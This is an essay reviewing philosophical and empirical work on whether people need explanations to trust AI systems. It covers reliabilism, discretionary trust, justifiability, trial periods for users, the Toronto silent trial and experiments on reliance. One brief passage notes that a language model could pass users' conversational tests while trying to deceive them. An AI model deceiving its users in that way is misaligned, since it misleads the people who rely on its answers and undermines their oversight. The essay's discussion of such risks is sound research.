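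Trusting a reliable program doesn't require doctors to obey it. Durán and Jongsma want people to keep assessing its recommendations, and Ganapini distinguishes believing what a system reports from treating it as sufficient reason to act. For example, a program could correctly identify a melanoma in a 95-year-old who is dying of something else, and the dermatologist might sensibly decide not to treat it.

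A program's general reliability is also a poor guide to whether a particular output is correct. The philosopher Maya Krishnan, who likewise appeals to reliabilism, suggests some ways to judge individual outputs without explanations. Software can flag a mole that looks unlike anything in the training data. Developers can also test which features a program responds to. If it responds to different features from the dermatologist and reaches the same diagnosis, she has two independent grounds for it. Buijsman thinks this helps, but not enough. A warning that a mole is unusual does not show whether the program handled it sensibly. And if the program and the dermatologist use the same features but disagree, a list of those features won't settle who is right. If she disagreed with a colleague, she would ask for reasons. Buijsman suspects that whether an AI's reasons would help her spot its mistakes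 is partly an empirical question.

### Baron's argument

In *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025), Baron distinguishes seven notions of trust and argues that explainability is not necessary for any important kind of trust in AI. Baron discussed several of these notions in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a radio interview on Philosopher's Zone.

Baron begins with reliance. Whether a patient has a disease is a fact about the patient, so developers can measure a diagnostic program's accuracy by comparing its diagnoses with what patients turn out to have. They can repeat the test in America, Australia and Europe to see whether the accuracy holds up. They can do all this without looking inside the program.

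Baron also denies that drivers can rely on cars they don't understand only because engineers understand them. Suppose you find an alien device that suggests recipes, and over time you learn that its suggestions match your tastes very well. Nobody can explain the device, even in principle, but it seems reasonable to keep using its recipes. Explainability is therefore not necessary for relying on the device, though Baron accepts that it would make relying on it easier for people.

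Moderate notions of trust add something to reliance without requiring the system to have a mind. One is that trusting something means relying on it without constantly questioning whether you should. Baron points out that people can decide to adopt this attitude, often because endless questioning would stop them from getting anything done. A good record makes the attitude reasonable, and most people already take it towards most of the technology they use. Another notion is that trusting a system means giving it discretion, much as a client gives a lawyer power of attorney. The user predicts that the system will do what its designers said, and also thinks that it ought to. People have similar expectations of a car under warranty, and if it breaks down they can reasonably blame the manufacturer, though not the car.

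Strong notions of trust are more personal. If you trust a friend in this sense to look after your cat, you expect her to do it out of goodwill or because she feels an obligation to you. That expectation is reasonable only if you have some understanding of why she acts as she does. Baron therefore agrees that strong trust requires explanations. But current AI systems almost certainly have no goodwill or moral commitments, so strong trust in them would be a mistake no matter how well anyone explained them. People can still have strong trust in a system's designers and the officials who use it, as they can with any technology.

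So no kind of trust that is appropriate for AI requires explanations. Like Baron, von Eschenbach and Ryan accept that people can rely on AI, so their disagreement with Baron about the moderate notions of trust is largely over whether the word "trust" applies.

The unquestioning attitude is harder to defend. If a doctor stops questioning a program because she has no time, her trust will not fall when the program gets worse, so it is not warranted in the sense Jacovi and colleagues define. A good record is a much better basis for trust, provided that someone else keeps it up to date and tells her if it changes.

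Baron still thinks explanations matter. In the interview, Baron imagines that Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, uses an AI system to calculate that someone owes it a lot of money. If its officials don't understand the system, they can only say that the AI worked it out, which gives the person no way to challenge the debt. Baron even suggests that society might be morally healthier, though probably less efficient, if people were less willing to rely on things they don't understand. Baron's argument is about trust, and it does not affect the rejected loan applicant's claim to an explanation.

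### Whether a good record extends to new cases

Ning Fan replied to Baron in the same journal, *Philosophy and Technology*. Fan's *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* argues that these systems are too opaque to be appropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025) defended Baron in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, arguing that the case for trusting unexplainable systems is stronger than Fan thinks. Robertson writes that Baron's claim holds "given a sound inductive basis", so the defence depends largely on what makes that basis sound.

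Trust in the alien device has about as good a basis as anyone could want, because its owner tastes every dish, knows at once whether it was good and loses little if it wasn't. Her tastes probably don't change much. But suppose she uses it to cook for a friend with kidney disease who has to limit potassium. Five hundred good dinners are no evidence that the device takes account of potassium. If she knew that it worked by matching flavours she had liked before, she would see the danger.

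An explanation can show people which cases a system's track record covers. This is most valuable when new cases differ from old ones, because people have no record for the new ones yet. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* describes trust in technology as "naïve" when it depends only on the principle that future events will be like past ones.

Baron's defenders can reply that explanations also depend on induction. An engineer who knows exactly how brakes work still assumes that steel will behave tomorrow as it did today. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) makes a similar point about the unavoidable risk of error, in reply to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen's view of AI in science. Koskinen argues that scientists manage their dependence on one another by trusting people who can take responsibility for their work. An AI application cannot take responsibility, so in Koskinen's view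 scientists can only rely on it, and because it is opaque their reliance is "blind". Peters agrees that science requires trust between people, but thinks that scientists can take appropriate responsibility for an opaque system.

Peters's point shows that explanations cannot remove the risk of error, but they may still reduce it. The cook would be safer if she knew how the device chose its recipes. Testing the device on low-potassium diets would also help, but only if she thought of potassium. Baron's argument is therefore strongest for narrow tasks, such as reading handwritten postcodes, that people repeat often in stable conditions with quick and clear results. It is weakest when cases are rare or conditions are changing, as they were for the hospitals that adopted Epic's algorithm at the start of the pandemic.

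### Who answers for a system that fails

A good record does not settle who is to blame when a system fails its users. Nickel (2022) addresses this in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence* by developing the idea that trust means giving discretion. On Nickel's account, a clinician trusts an AI application when she is disposed to let it answer some practical question because she expects both that it will answer well and that it should. For example, a doctor who once used a patient's chart and her own impressions to judge whether the patient would soon have to return to hospital might now rely largely on a colour-coded risk score.

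Nickel argues that if trust were only reliance without monitoring, a doctor whose trust proved unwise would have only herself to blame. On the discretionary account, the developers who invited her to use the score are obliged to make sure it works as it should. The application itself cannot have obligations. The doctor may never meet the developers, but people also trust delivery drivers they have never seen. Holding developers to this obligation partly answers Ryan's worry that talk of trusting AI lets them avoid responsibility.

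Nickel suggests four questions for deciding whether such trust is sound:

1. Which question is the clinician letting the application answer?
2. Are there good reasons to let it do so?
3. Does the clinician have access to those reasons?
4. Does its authority have proper limits?

Reliability is the most obvious good reason to trust an AI application, although lower costs and more consistent decisions can also count. Nickel warns against confusing these reasons with an explanation of a particular output. A doctor can have good grounds for using an application before she has seen any of its outputs.

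The third question makes this account stricter than pure reliabilism, because a clinician who knows nothing about a program's reliability lacks the reasons that would justify using it. Her trust is also unsound if the hospital uses the program, without her knowledge, to compare doctors' performance and she would object to that use. The fourth question covers doctors who follow a program when, using their own judgement, they should have known not to, or who lose skills through lack of practice.

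### The comparison with human decision-makers

In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that it would be a double standard to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people, whose decisions are also largely opaque. In *Justifiability and AI* (2026), Babic, Cohen and Savulescu make a similar comparison with judges. When an American appeals judge reviews a trial, she asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether there were legal errors. She doesn't try to find out what really motivated the trial judge, who might be a former prosecutor who favours the police, perhaps without knowing it.

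This comparison is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete account of how a model works, since nobody expects that of people. It is a weaker answer to someone who asks for reasons, because judges have to give them. In an earlier reply to a similar comparison, Peters argued that the reasons people give also affect what they do next. A judge who says she refused parole because a prisoner had not finished a course will feel some pressure to release him once he has, and others can accuse her of inconsistency if she does not. Her statement is informative about her future decisions even if it poorly describes what caused this one, whereas a heatmap does not constrain a model's later decisions in this way.

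The comparison between programs and doctors is more persuasive when it concerns results. If the alternative to an opaque program is a doctor who is equally hard to understand and more often wrong, opacity alone is a weak reason to reject the program. But patients know roughly how people fail from a lifetime among them, for instance when people are tired or in a hurry. They know much less about how a program might fail, even one that has been right a thousand times.

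### Requiring reasons only for certain decisions

Robbins rejects explainability as a general principle for AI, arguing that the need for an explanation depends on the harm a decision could do, not on what kind of thing made it. For example, people don't have to explain why they want Chinese food for dinner, but they do have to explain why they hit someone.

Robbins also presented a catch-22 for explainable AI in high-stakes decisions. An explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, but anyone who knows that, Robbins claimed, could write an ordinary program to apply them and would not need machine learning. Either of two replies is enough to defeat this argument. Buijsman replies that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write down rules, just as they can tell whether someone is a good driver but would struggle to describe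 in full how to drive. Babic and colleagues add that a law school might know that only college grades and test scores should count and still need machine learning to find the best way to combine them.

*When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) offers a better way to decide where explanations matter, by asking whether anyone can check the output. If a program labels a mole cancerous, a doctor will order a biopsy, and the biopsy result matters far more than knowing that the program responded to a pattern at the mole's edge. An explanation might suggest new hypotheses to cancer researchers, but Robbins thinks it has no ethical value for the doctor or patient.

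Nobody can check in this way whether a hiring program picked the best candidate. Even if the chosen candidate does well, a better one may have applied, and members of a hiring committee disagree about what makes a candidate good. They need to assess the program's reasons. Robbins doubts that post hoc explanations can supply those reasons, and compares relying on such explanations to judging a translation from German without knowing any German. The remedy is to avoid black-box models when a decision requires reasons.

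This also limits the case for tested reliability, because people who cannot agree on the right answers have nothing to test a system against. Even outputs that Robbins counts as checkable can go unchecked in practice, as with the moles that the dermatologist leaves alone. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but not whether the people it rejected would have. In both examples, the hidden errors are the ones that most harm the patient or applicant. A trial in which doctors biopsied every mole would reveal the missed cancers, but ordinary use would not.

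### Justifying decisions instead of explaining them

Babic and colleagues propose "justifiability" as the aim. They distinguish the reason that led someone to act from a reason that justifies the act. Suppose John donates blood because he may have caught a disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. This explains what he did but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. Post hoc explanations of AI are meant to reveal what led to the system's output, but Babic and colleagues think they usually fail. They argue that a right to a justification is what matters to people affected by a decision.

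Babic and colleagues give the example of Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. Justifying his place would mean comparing him with the other patients on how much he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he would live afterwards. It might also mean insisting that race must never count, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues want people to do this moral reasoning themselves and are sceptical of attempts to automate it. They don't expect a justification for every output, since a trading program produces far too many. Decisions about organs or medical care probably do need one, and for less sensitive decisions people might be able to request one, as they can request an appeal. They conclude that people can trust a model that is both reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it.

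One of their own examples shows what this proposal could miss. To prove that understanding a system is not enough for trust, they imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates organs fairly except that it marks down patients who drive red sports cars. Anyone who understood it would trust it less, but its transparency is also what would make the fault easy to find. If the algorithm were opaque, the overall distribution of organs might look fair, and Tom might receive a respectable justification that had nothing to do with his car, even though he lost his place because of it.

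Babic and colleagues admit that an appeals judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. So the actual cause of a decision matters, at least when it is bad enough, and a justification written afterwards may not reveal it. Testers could find the red-car rule by changing the car in Tom's file and rerunning the algorithm, but they would need a reason to try it.

### When explanation fails under good conditions

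People who want explanations will sometimes have to do without them. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) describes a mathematical model in which an explanation can fail even when both parties are honest, want it to succeed and communicate perfectly.

In the model, the explainer knows N_R concepts, including the one that needs explaining, and the listener already knows N_K of the others. The explainer has to find one of these shared concepts and connect it to the new one. For example, an engineer who wants to explain a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to a doctor might do well to start with the practice of seeking second opinions, but might not think of it. The explainer tries one concept at a time. Truong and colleagues assume that all the explainer's concepts are connected, so that any shared concept will do. The average number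 of attempts is then

E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1).

If the explainer knows 300 concepts, success takes 30 attempts on average when the listener shares 9 of them and 10 attempts when the listener shares 29.

Each attempt costs time, and neither party knows how much they have in common. They continue only while the expected benefit of another attempt is greater than its cost. The expected benefit of attempt t is

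B × μ_t / (N_R − t),

where B is the benefit of a successful explanation and μ_t is their current estimate of the number of shared concepts. Suppose they start out thinking that every possible amount of overlap is equally likely. They will give the first attempt a one in two chance of success. After one failure they will give the next attempt a one in three chance, after two failures one in four, and so on. If each attempt costs a tenth of B, it makes sense to stop after eight failures. With 9 shared concepts out of 300, this will happen about 78% of the time, even though the parties do have common ground.

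People who are confident that they have a lot in common will keep trying to explain for longer. But if the explainer knows more and what they have in common stays the same, each attempt is less likely to succeed. Truong and colleagues infer that the expertise that makes an AI system valuable also makes its outputs harder to explain, and that people may always have to take some of them on trust.

The conditions in the model are not entirely ideal, because the explainer cannot ask what the listener knows, as a good teacher would and a language model can. In other ways the model makes explanation easier than it really is, since any shared concept leads to the new one and the listener will accept a chain of reasoning of any length. The model therefore shows how an explanation could fail for lack of time, but not how often this happens in practice.

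Trust isn't warranted just because an explanation has failed. Truong and colleagues consider trust an inferior substitute for understanding, because people who accept an output without understanding it cannot adapt it to new circumstances or teach it to others. They also worry that people will trust language models because of plausible but spurious explanations, and then ask for fewer explanations in future. They want developers to build verifiable records of reliability in particular domains, so that people can trust AI systems as they trust calculators. This might favour specialised systems, since a calculator performs the same few operations every time, whereas people can ask a general-purpose model to do something nobody has tested.

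## The case for a trial period in which users learn to rely on a system

A hospital can establish that a program is right about most moles without its dermatologists knowing which ones the program gets wrong. An explanation might help them find out, but so might practice. The colleague who had used the program for six months knew, without any explanation, that it makes mistakes when hair lies across the mole. The case for a trial period is that users who had learned such patterns under supervision would not need to know why the system reaches its answers, as long as they could predict when it would succeed or fail.

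A made-up example shows how much such knowledge could help. Suppose the program is right about 80 of 100 moles, and the dermatologist is right 80% of the time, whatever the mole looks like. Hair covers 15 of the moles. The program gets 10 of those wrong, along with 10 of the other 85. If she always follows it, she will be right about 80 moles. If she uses her own judgment whenever she sees hair, and follows the program otherwise, she will be right about 75 of the moles without hair and 12 of those with it, or 87 in total. According to Jacovi and colleagues, trust in a model's correctness depends on patterns like this one, which she found by watching the program.

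Nobody seems to have published a full proposal under the name of a trial, probation or accustomisation period, so it has to be pieced together from several authors. The philosopher Nathan Wood comes closest in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026). He argues that people who work with opaque AI in medicine or war should think of themselves as "handlers", as people who work with dogs do, and should eventually treat these systems as collaborators. Guckert, Gumpfer and colleagues (2021) describe a related framework in *A Conceptual Framework for Establishing Trust in Real World Intelligent Systems*. Experts explore a system's results, compare them with the solution they expected, and accept or reject them, and their expectations change as they go. This may well increase trust, but a user who only compares the results with her own opinion won't discover which was right.

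### Wood's argument from military AI

The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross both treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of AI in war. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that both overrate its value to the soldiers who deploy the systems. Many autonomous weapons contain little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for instance, flies towards the radio signals of a radar station. Soldiers need to know when it is likely to hit the wrong target, and their training is supposed to teach them this without turning them into engineers.

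Opaque systems are harder to predict. If a system operates with no human watching, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. Explanations given beforehand don't help much either, because nobody can foresee every angle, temperature and lighting condition the system will meet. Any list short enough to use would leave out some factors that might matter.

A soldier who can overrule the system can at least read its explanation, but may have only seconds to do so. Wood borrows an example from Rudin in which one heatmap shows why a program identified a Siberian husky in a picture, and a nearly identical heatmap shows why it identified a flute in the same picture. A soldier who has seen the system do well many times might take such a heatmap as justification for firing. A more detailed explanation might expose the mistake, but it would take longer to read and might require training in computer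 science.

Wood thinks that explanations are mainly useful to engineers, who need to know why a system did something so they can improve or repair it. A soldier needs first-hand knowledge of the particular system, which comes from training with it. Explanations could make this training less likely. If a system provides explanations, a commander might assume that someone trained on a similar system can take it over, or that any thoughtful person can supervise it. Explainability would then become what Wood calls a "check box" that lets an army deploy a system without anyone who can handle it. This worry about institutions is plausible, but Wood gives no example of an army that has cut its training for this reason.

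Wood discusses the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. The causes included overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units. Wood concludes that explaining the system's inner workings would not have addressed the problem. That seems right, but the case is weaker evidence for training by use, because long, successful use of a system can also make people overconfident in it.

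Wood's positive argument compares military AI systems with combat dogs. A dog's mind is opaque, yet its handler can usually tell when it is about to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand much more about what drives dogs but be worse at predicting that particular dog. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog called Buddy, including sniffing in case there is food and sniffing because Buddy knows there is food and wants to reach it first. The second kind is faster, but a stranger who was told this would not know what speed to compare it with. Wood therefore wants each military system, or small group of linked systems, to have a dedicated handler, who would ideally start working with it while engineers are still training it.

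Wood sorts Buddy's sniffing by motive, however. Wood knows the dog well enough to have a working theory of why Buddy does things, and this theory is much of what makes Buddy predictable. So the example suggests that explanations are of little use to strangers, but it leaves open whether they would help someone who already knows how a system normally behaves. Programs also differ from dogs in ways that matter for training users. A developer can change a program overnight, and the user's knowledge may then be out of date. But a thousand hospitals can run identical copies of a program, so what one user learns about it could help all the others, an advantage that dog handlers don't have.

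Wood's 2026 article clarifies what a handler should be able to predict. It draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use "trust" to cover four qualities: being reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. A targeting system could hit enemy vehicles almost every time while taking no account of nearby civilians. A handler who had practised with it only on an empty range would learn how accurate it is but not whether it holds fire when civilians are nearby. A trial would therefore have to include situations in which the right decision is to hold fire, just as a trial of the mole program would have to include plenty of moles that a dermatologist should leave alone.

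### An experiment comparing practice with documentation

Wood argues by analogy. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that bears more directly on the question. Sixty people played a reconnaissance game in which they flew one aircraft and a rule-based program flew another. Together they had to identify targets and, at greater risk, the weapons carried by hostile ones. One group of 20 first read a six-page document about how the program made decisions and what it was good at. Another group had a practice round with the program. The control group learned only how to give the program commands.

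| | Documentation | Practice round | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1287 | 1295 | 1275 |
| Questions right about the program's behaviour (of 3) | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the preparation did change how people played. Both prepared groups were quicker to send the program's aircraft, which was tougher than their own, to do the dangerous work. People who had practised were more willing to let the program set its own priorities. People who had read the document controlled it more closely and took fewer risks. Eight of them said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read.

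Practice also left gaps in people's understanding of the program. About 90% of those who had practised could predict whether it would make a detour on its way to a new area, which they could easily have seen it do, but only about 47% could predict which targets it would choose. In interviews, 23 of the 60 participants said that understanding how the program made decisions was valuable because it helped them anticipate its actions. But most had no use for the exact formulas behind its priorities.

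The experiment is a weak test of a proper trial period. The practice lasted one round, and everyone then played four more rounds with the program, so the control group soon had plenty of practice too. The experiment does suggest that people learn different things from reading and from practice, and Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation, structured training and free experimentation.

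### Running a model at will

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, also thinks that people can come to trust a system without understanding how it works, but rejects comparisons with living things and treats an AI model as a tool. Given the same input, including any random numbers it uses, the model always produces the same output. A user can therefore repeat a test as often as she likes and change one detail at a time, which is not possible with a dog.

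Shen arranges the access that people have to a model as a ladder:

| Level | Access | What the person can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't know that the model exists | Nothing |
| 1 | Knows about it but can run it only to a limited extent | What kinds of input and output it has |
| 2 | Can run it at will without seeing inside | How it performs on any task and any data |
| 3 | Can run it at will and understand its workings | What it has learned and how it makes decisions |

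Shen argues that level 2 is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. The argument starts from the idea that deciding whether to trust a model means estimating

P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour),

where the contract is whatever the user trusts the model to do. Someone who can run the model on any task and any data can collect all the evidence about its behaviour that this estimate needs. Level 2 is therefore sufficient, and interpretability is not necessary.

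Shen argues that interpretability isn't sufficient either, because understanding how something works is often a poor guide to what it will do. Programmers test complicated code even after reading it carefully, and doctors want trials of a drug even when they know its mechanism. Shen concludes that people usually need to run a model before they can trust it, but limits this claim to "many real problems", since anyone could judge a very simple model by reading it.

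A trial period may be sufficient for users to learn when to rely on a system, but it can take a lot of work. A dermatologist could run a diagnostic program on a million photographs of moles and learn nothing about its accuracy unless she knew which moles were cancerous. She would also need photographs like the ones her clinic will take. Shen admits that the effort can be enormous and that interpretability can reduce it, especially when people are looking for faults. For example, researchers found that an image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoon next to it. Anyone who knows this can predict that the classifier will do badly on chocolate sauce without a spoon, whereas someone who could only run it would have to think of testing that case.

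Shen's ladder also shows that users learn only a limited amount about a system from ordinary use. A dermatologist who sees the program's answers only for her own patients is much closer to level 1 than to level 2. A hospital could help her reach a higher level by giving her old photographs with known biopsy results and letting her alter them. She could draw hair across a mole or darken the picture, and see in an afternoon whether the diagnosis changes.

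Ordinary use works well as a trial period when checking is easy. Shen mentions that people who receive a pacemaker often check their own pulse at first and gradually stop as they come to trust the device. This is a good small trial period because the patient can check the device at any moment without relying on it. By contrast, a dermatologist who wants to check a diagnosis has to wait for a pathologist.

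Shen and Wood disagree about whether users can pass on what they learn. Shen wants developers to collect most of the evidence and present it to users, as lawyers present evidence to a jury. Wood thinks familiarity gives people an understanding they often cannot put into words. If Wood is right, every new user has to start from the beginning, and a hospital loses some of its knowledge of a program whenever an experienced doctor leaves. If Shen is right, the hospital can keep a list of known failures and use the trial to teach it. The problem with hair would fit easily on such a list, but a vague sense that the program does badly on a certain kind of photograph would not, at least until someone worked out what the photographs had in common.

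### Questioning a system that can answer

People can ask a language model almost anything, so no set of practice cases will cover all the ways they might use one. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematical geneticist Simon Myers suggest that users should test such a system as they test one another, by talking to it. They list five methods:

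- asking what it would say if an assumption changed
- asking it to justify what it says and does
- checking that its answers to related questions are consistent
- seeing whether it stays coherent over a long conversation
- cross-examining it about contradictions, including with what it said on another day

A pharmacist could ask a model for the right dose of a drug that the kidneys clear from the body, then ask again for a patient whose kidneys are failing. If the model gives the same dose, she has found a serious weakness without knowing how the model works.

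Chater and Myers accept that a model's justification may have no reliable connection with what produced its answer. They think the same is often true of people, who make up plausible reasons for their choices without realising it. We can still deal with one another because we challenge what people say and remember it. In this method, a written explanation can be useful without being faithful, since the user treats it as another output to check against the rest.

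The two also admit that a system could pass every test and still be unreliable in ways that matter, or be trying to deceive the user. They accept that research into the inner workings of AI remains important for safety. If a model contradicts itself, at least one of its answers is wrong, but a model can also give the same wrong dose every time. The pharmacist can therefore find reasons to distrust the model by talking to it, but to find good reasons to trust it, she also has to check the dose in another source.

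Chater and Myers want this questioning to continue for as long as people use the system, so they recommend something more like a permanent habit than a trial period.

### What clinicians ask for

Recent interviews suggest that some clinicians would welcome a period of learning a system by using it, although they tend to want explanations too. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 heart-care professionals in Germany three kinds of explanation for a program's prediction that a patient's heart failure would get worse. Five stressed that trust takes a long time to build and depends on continuous use. Haas and colleagues conclude that explanations can support this process but cannot replace it, and they recommend proper onboarding and practice with concrete cases. The explanations also needed some introduction, since several participants thought that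 a table of hypothetical changes to a patient's blood values showed how the values had changed over time.

For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina about a mock-up of a program that predicts when treatment will fail. One provider, who felt "inherently distrustful of AI", would consider adopting it after a chance to "use it in parallel with what I normally do". This provider also wanted to see enough of how it worked, and evidence that it helped. Another would look for an explanation only when the program's prediction differed from their own.

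Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, watched five psychologists at a Danish online clinic try out a program on four invented patients. The program suggested which of four conditions to treat. One patient was hard to assess because all the usual questionnaire scores were low. The program's explanation pointed to an answer reporting a phobia, which several of the psychologists had missed. They still wanted data on how often the program was right.

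One psychologist trusted the program more by the end of the session, "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added that both of them might be wrong. Her caution is sensible, because agreement with a competent psychologist is only some evidence that the program is competent too. For the program to improve her decisions, she needs to know which of them is more likely to be right when they disagree, and their agreement doesn't show that.

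These studies are small, and no participant used a working system with their own patients. Their answers are good evidence of what clinicians think would win their trust, but much weaker evidence of what would make that trust warranted. The studies are still evidence against treating explanations and trial periods as alternatives. The clinician in South Carolina asked for both, and the Danish psychologists learned something about a patient from an explanation during what was in effect a short practice session.

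### How a trial could run

Together, these ideas suggest a trial with four stages, which are a silent stage, parallel use, feedback on outcomes and widening authority, although no single author proposes this sequence. Hospitals already use the silent stage, and the clinician interviewed by Wu and colleagues asked for something like parallel use. Feedback on outcomes fills a gap in the framework of Guckert and colleagues, in which users accept or reject results but may not find out who was right. Widening authority fits Shen's view that evidence about a system's behaviour should help determine how closely humans stay involved.

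| Stage | What happens | What the user should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The system processes real cases, but users don't see its outputs | Nothing yet, though the hospital learns how well the system works on its patients |
| Parallel use | The user records her own decision and then sees the system's | Where the two of them disagree |
| Outcome feedback | The user finds out who was right | Which kinds of case the system gets wrong, and which she gets wrong herself |
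| Widening authority | The user begins to act on the output in the kinds of case she can predict well | Whether her predictions still hold when she relies on them |

*The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes a trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The team had developed a model to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, it scored 0.90 on earlier data but 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than guessing. The team found that the new patients differed from the earlier ones in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two new sets of patients. The failure did not affect anyone's treatment because clinicians had not seen the model's predictions.

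During parallel use, the dermatologist should decide before she sees the program's answer, because otherwise it might influence her. Deciding first also produces the paired decisions that researchers use to measure appropriate reliance. After she sees the program's answer, but before the pathology report arrives, the hospital could also ask her how likely she thinks the program is to be right. If her estimates have not improved by the end of the trial, she has not learned what the trial was meant to teach, even if she has become comfortable with the program.

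Feedback will often overlap with parallel use and is probably the hardest part to arrange, because she gets no pathology report for the moles she leaves alone. To learn about cancers that she and the program both missed, she would have to call some patients back months later. Without these follow-ups, she would learn to recognise the program's false alarms but not its most dangerous errors.

Some of the Danish psychologists would begin widening the program's authority by letting it send straightforward cases on to an interview, but one saw an ethical problem in letting it turn people away. Similarly, a dermatology clinic might first use its program to move patients with suspicious moles up the waiting list, and only much later, if ever, to cancel appointments. The program's authority could also differ between users and between kinds of case. A dermatologist who predicts its mistakes well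 on ordinary skin but badly under fingernails could rely on it for ordinary skin and keep making her own decisions about fingernails. After a major update to the program, she might have to go back to parallel use.

### Testing the system and training the user

A silent trial tests the system but doesn't train its future users. In Toronto, the developers learned a great deal about their model, but a clinician who started using it the day after the trial would have had no experience judging when to rely on it. Conversely, a doctor could practise on old cases until she was very good at spotting a program's mistakes, without the hospital learning anything new about how the program performs on current patients.

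Testing and training also call for different cases. To test a system, a hospital needs patients in their usual proportions, but that mixture is inefficient for training. If a program is right 95% of the time and a doctor sees 20 moles a week, she will see about one error a week and may take months to notice what the errors have in common. Her supervisor could instead collect the errors from the silent stage and show her many of them in one session. The supervisor would have to tell her that these cases were unusual, or she might think the program was much worse than it is.

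A program may pass its test while a particular doctor fails to learn when to rely on it. The hospital could then give her more training or limit how she uses it. A mediocre program could still be useful to a doctor who knows its weaknesses very well.

Developers would still have to make their systems transparent if there were a trial of this kind. Haas and colleagues point out that in Europe a medical AI system generally needs certification before anyone can evaluate it in live clinical practice, and that developers have to demonstrate the system's transparency to get it certified. Until a system is certified, doctors may have to practise with it on past or simulated cases, where a mistake cannot harm a patient.

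## Whether explanations help people rely on AI when it is right

A dermatologist can take months to learn in a trial period how a program tends to behave, but she can read an explanation in seconds. If explanations helped her tell the program's right answers from its wrong ones, she would have much less need for the trial. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments to test this. The results look contradictory, partly because the experiments measure different things.

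An explanation could change how much people say they trust a system, how often they follow its advice, or how well they tell its good advice from its bad advice. Only the last makes reliance more appropriate. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) describe the "explainability-trust hypothesis", a common assumption in the field that explaining a system makes people trust it more. They point out that an explanation can also reveal that a system is wrong. Lower trust may therefore be a sign that the explanation worked.

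### When people can also read the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw an AI system's verdict, its level of certainty and two documents behind the verdict, which they could open. The verdict was correct for half the claims. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. A control group got only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. Participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

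The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts. In all three groups, people used between 71% and 76% of the right verdicts and between 32% and 39% of the wrong ones. The gap between these two rates, which reflects how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones, was 37 percentage points in both the control group and the group given explanations of the verdict, and 39 in the group given explanations of the uncertainty. Explanations didn't change how much people trusted the system either. People rated the explanations about 3.8 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.3 for the control group's restatement.

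Participants used the evidence most, saying it had informed 68% of their decisions, compared with 52% for the explanations. All but three people opened at least one document. In the control group, 83% opened every document, compared with a little over half of those given explanations. The explanations seem to have saved people some reading without making their decisions noticeably better or worse. That could help someone with many claims to check, though advocates of explainability usually promise a different benefit.

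Everyone in the experiment had the evidence, so the results cannot show how people would have done without it, or whether evidence does what explanations were supposed to do. In an early version of the task, participants became so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI's verdicts and explanations. To keep their attention on the AI, the researchers changed the question and added a time limit of five minutes per claim.

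*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun, reprints this experiment, so the two publications are not separate evidence. The thesis reports a moderate positive correlation between trust and reliance among these 208 people, but within each of the three groups the correlation was negative, between −0.17 and −0.35. The groups hardly differed in average trust or reliance, so combining them could not have produced a clearly positive correlation, and at least one of these figures is probably a mistake.

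### Explanations written by language models

Chatbots usually give people an answer, some supporting details and perhaps a few links, without showing the evidence on the same screen. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

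| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

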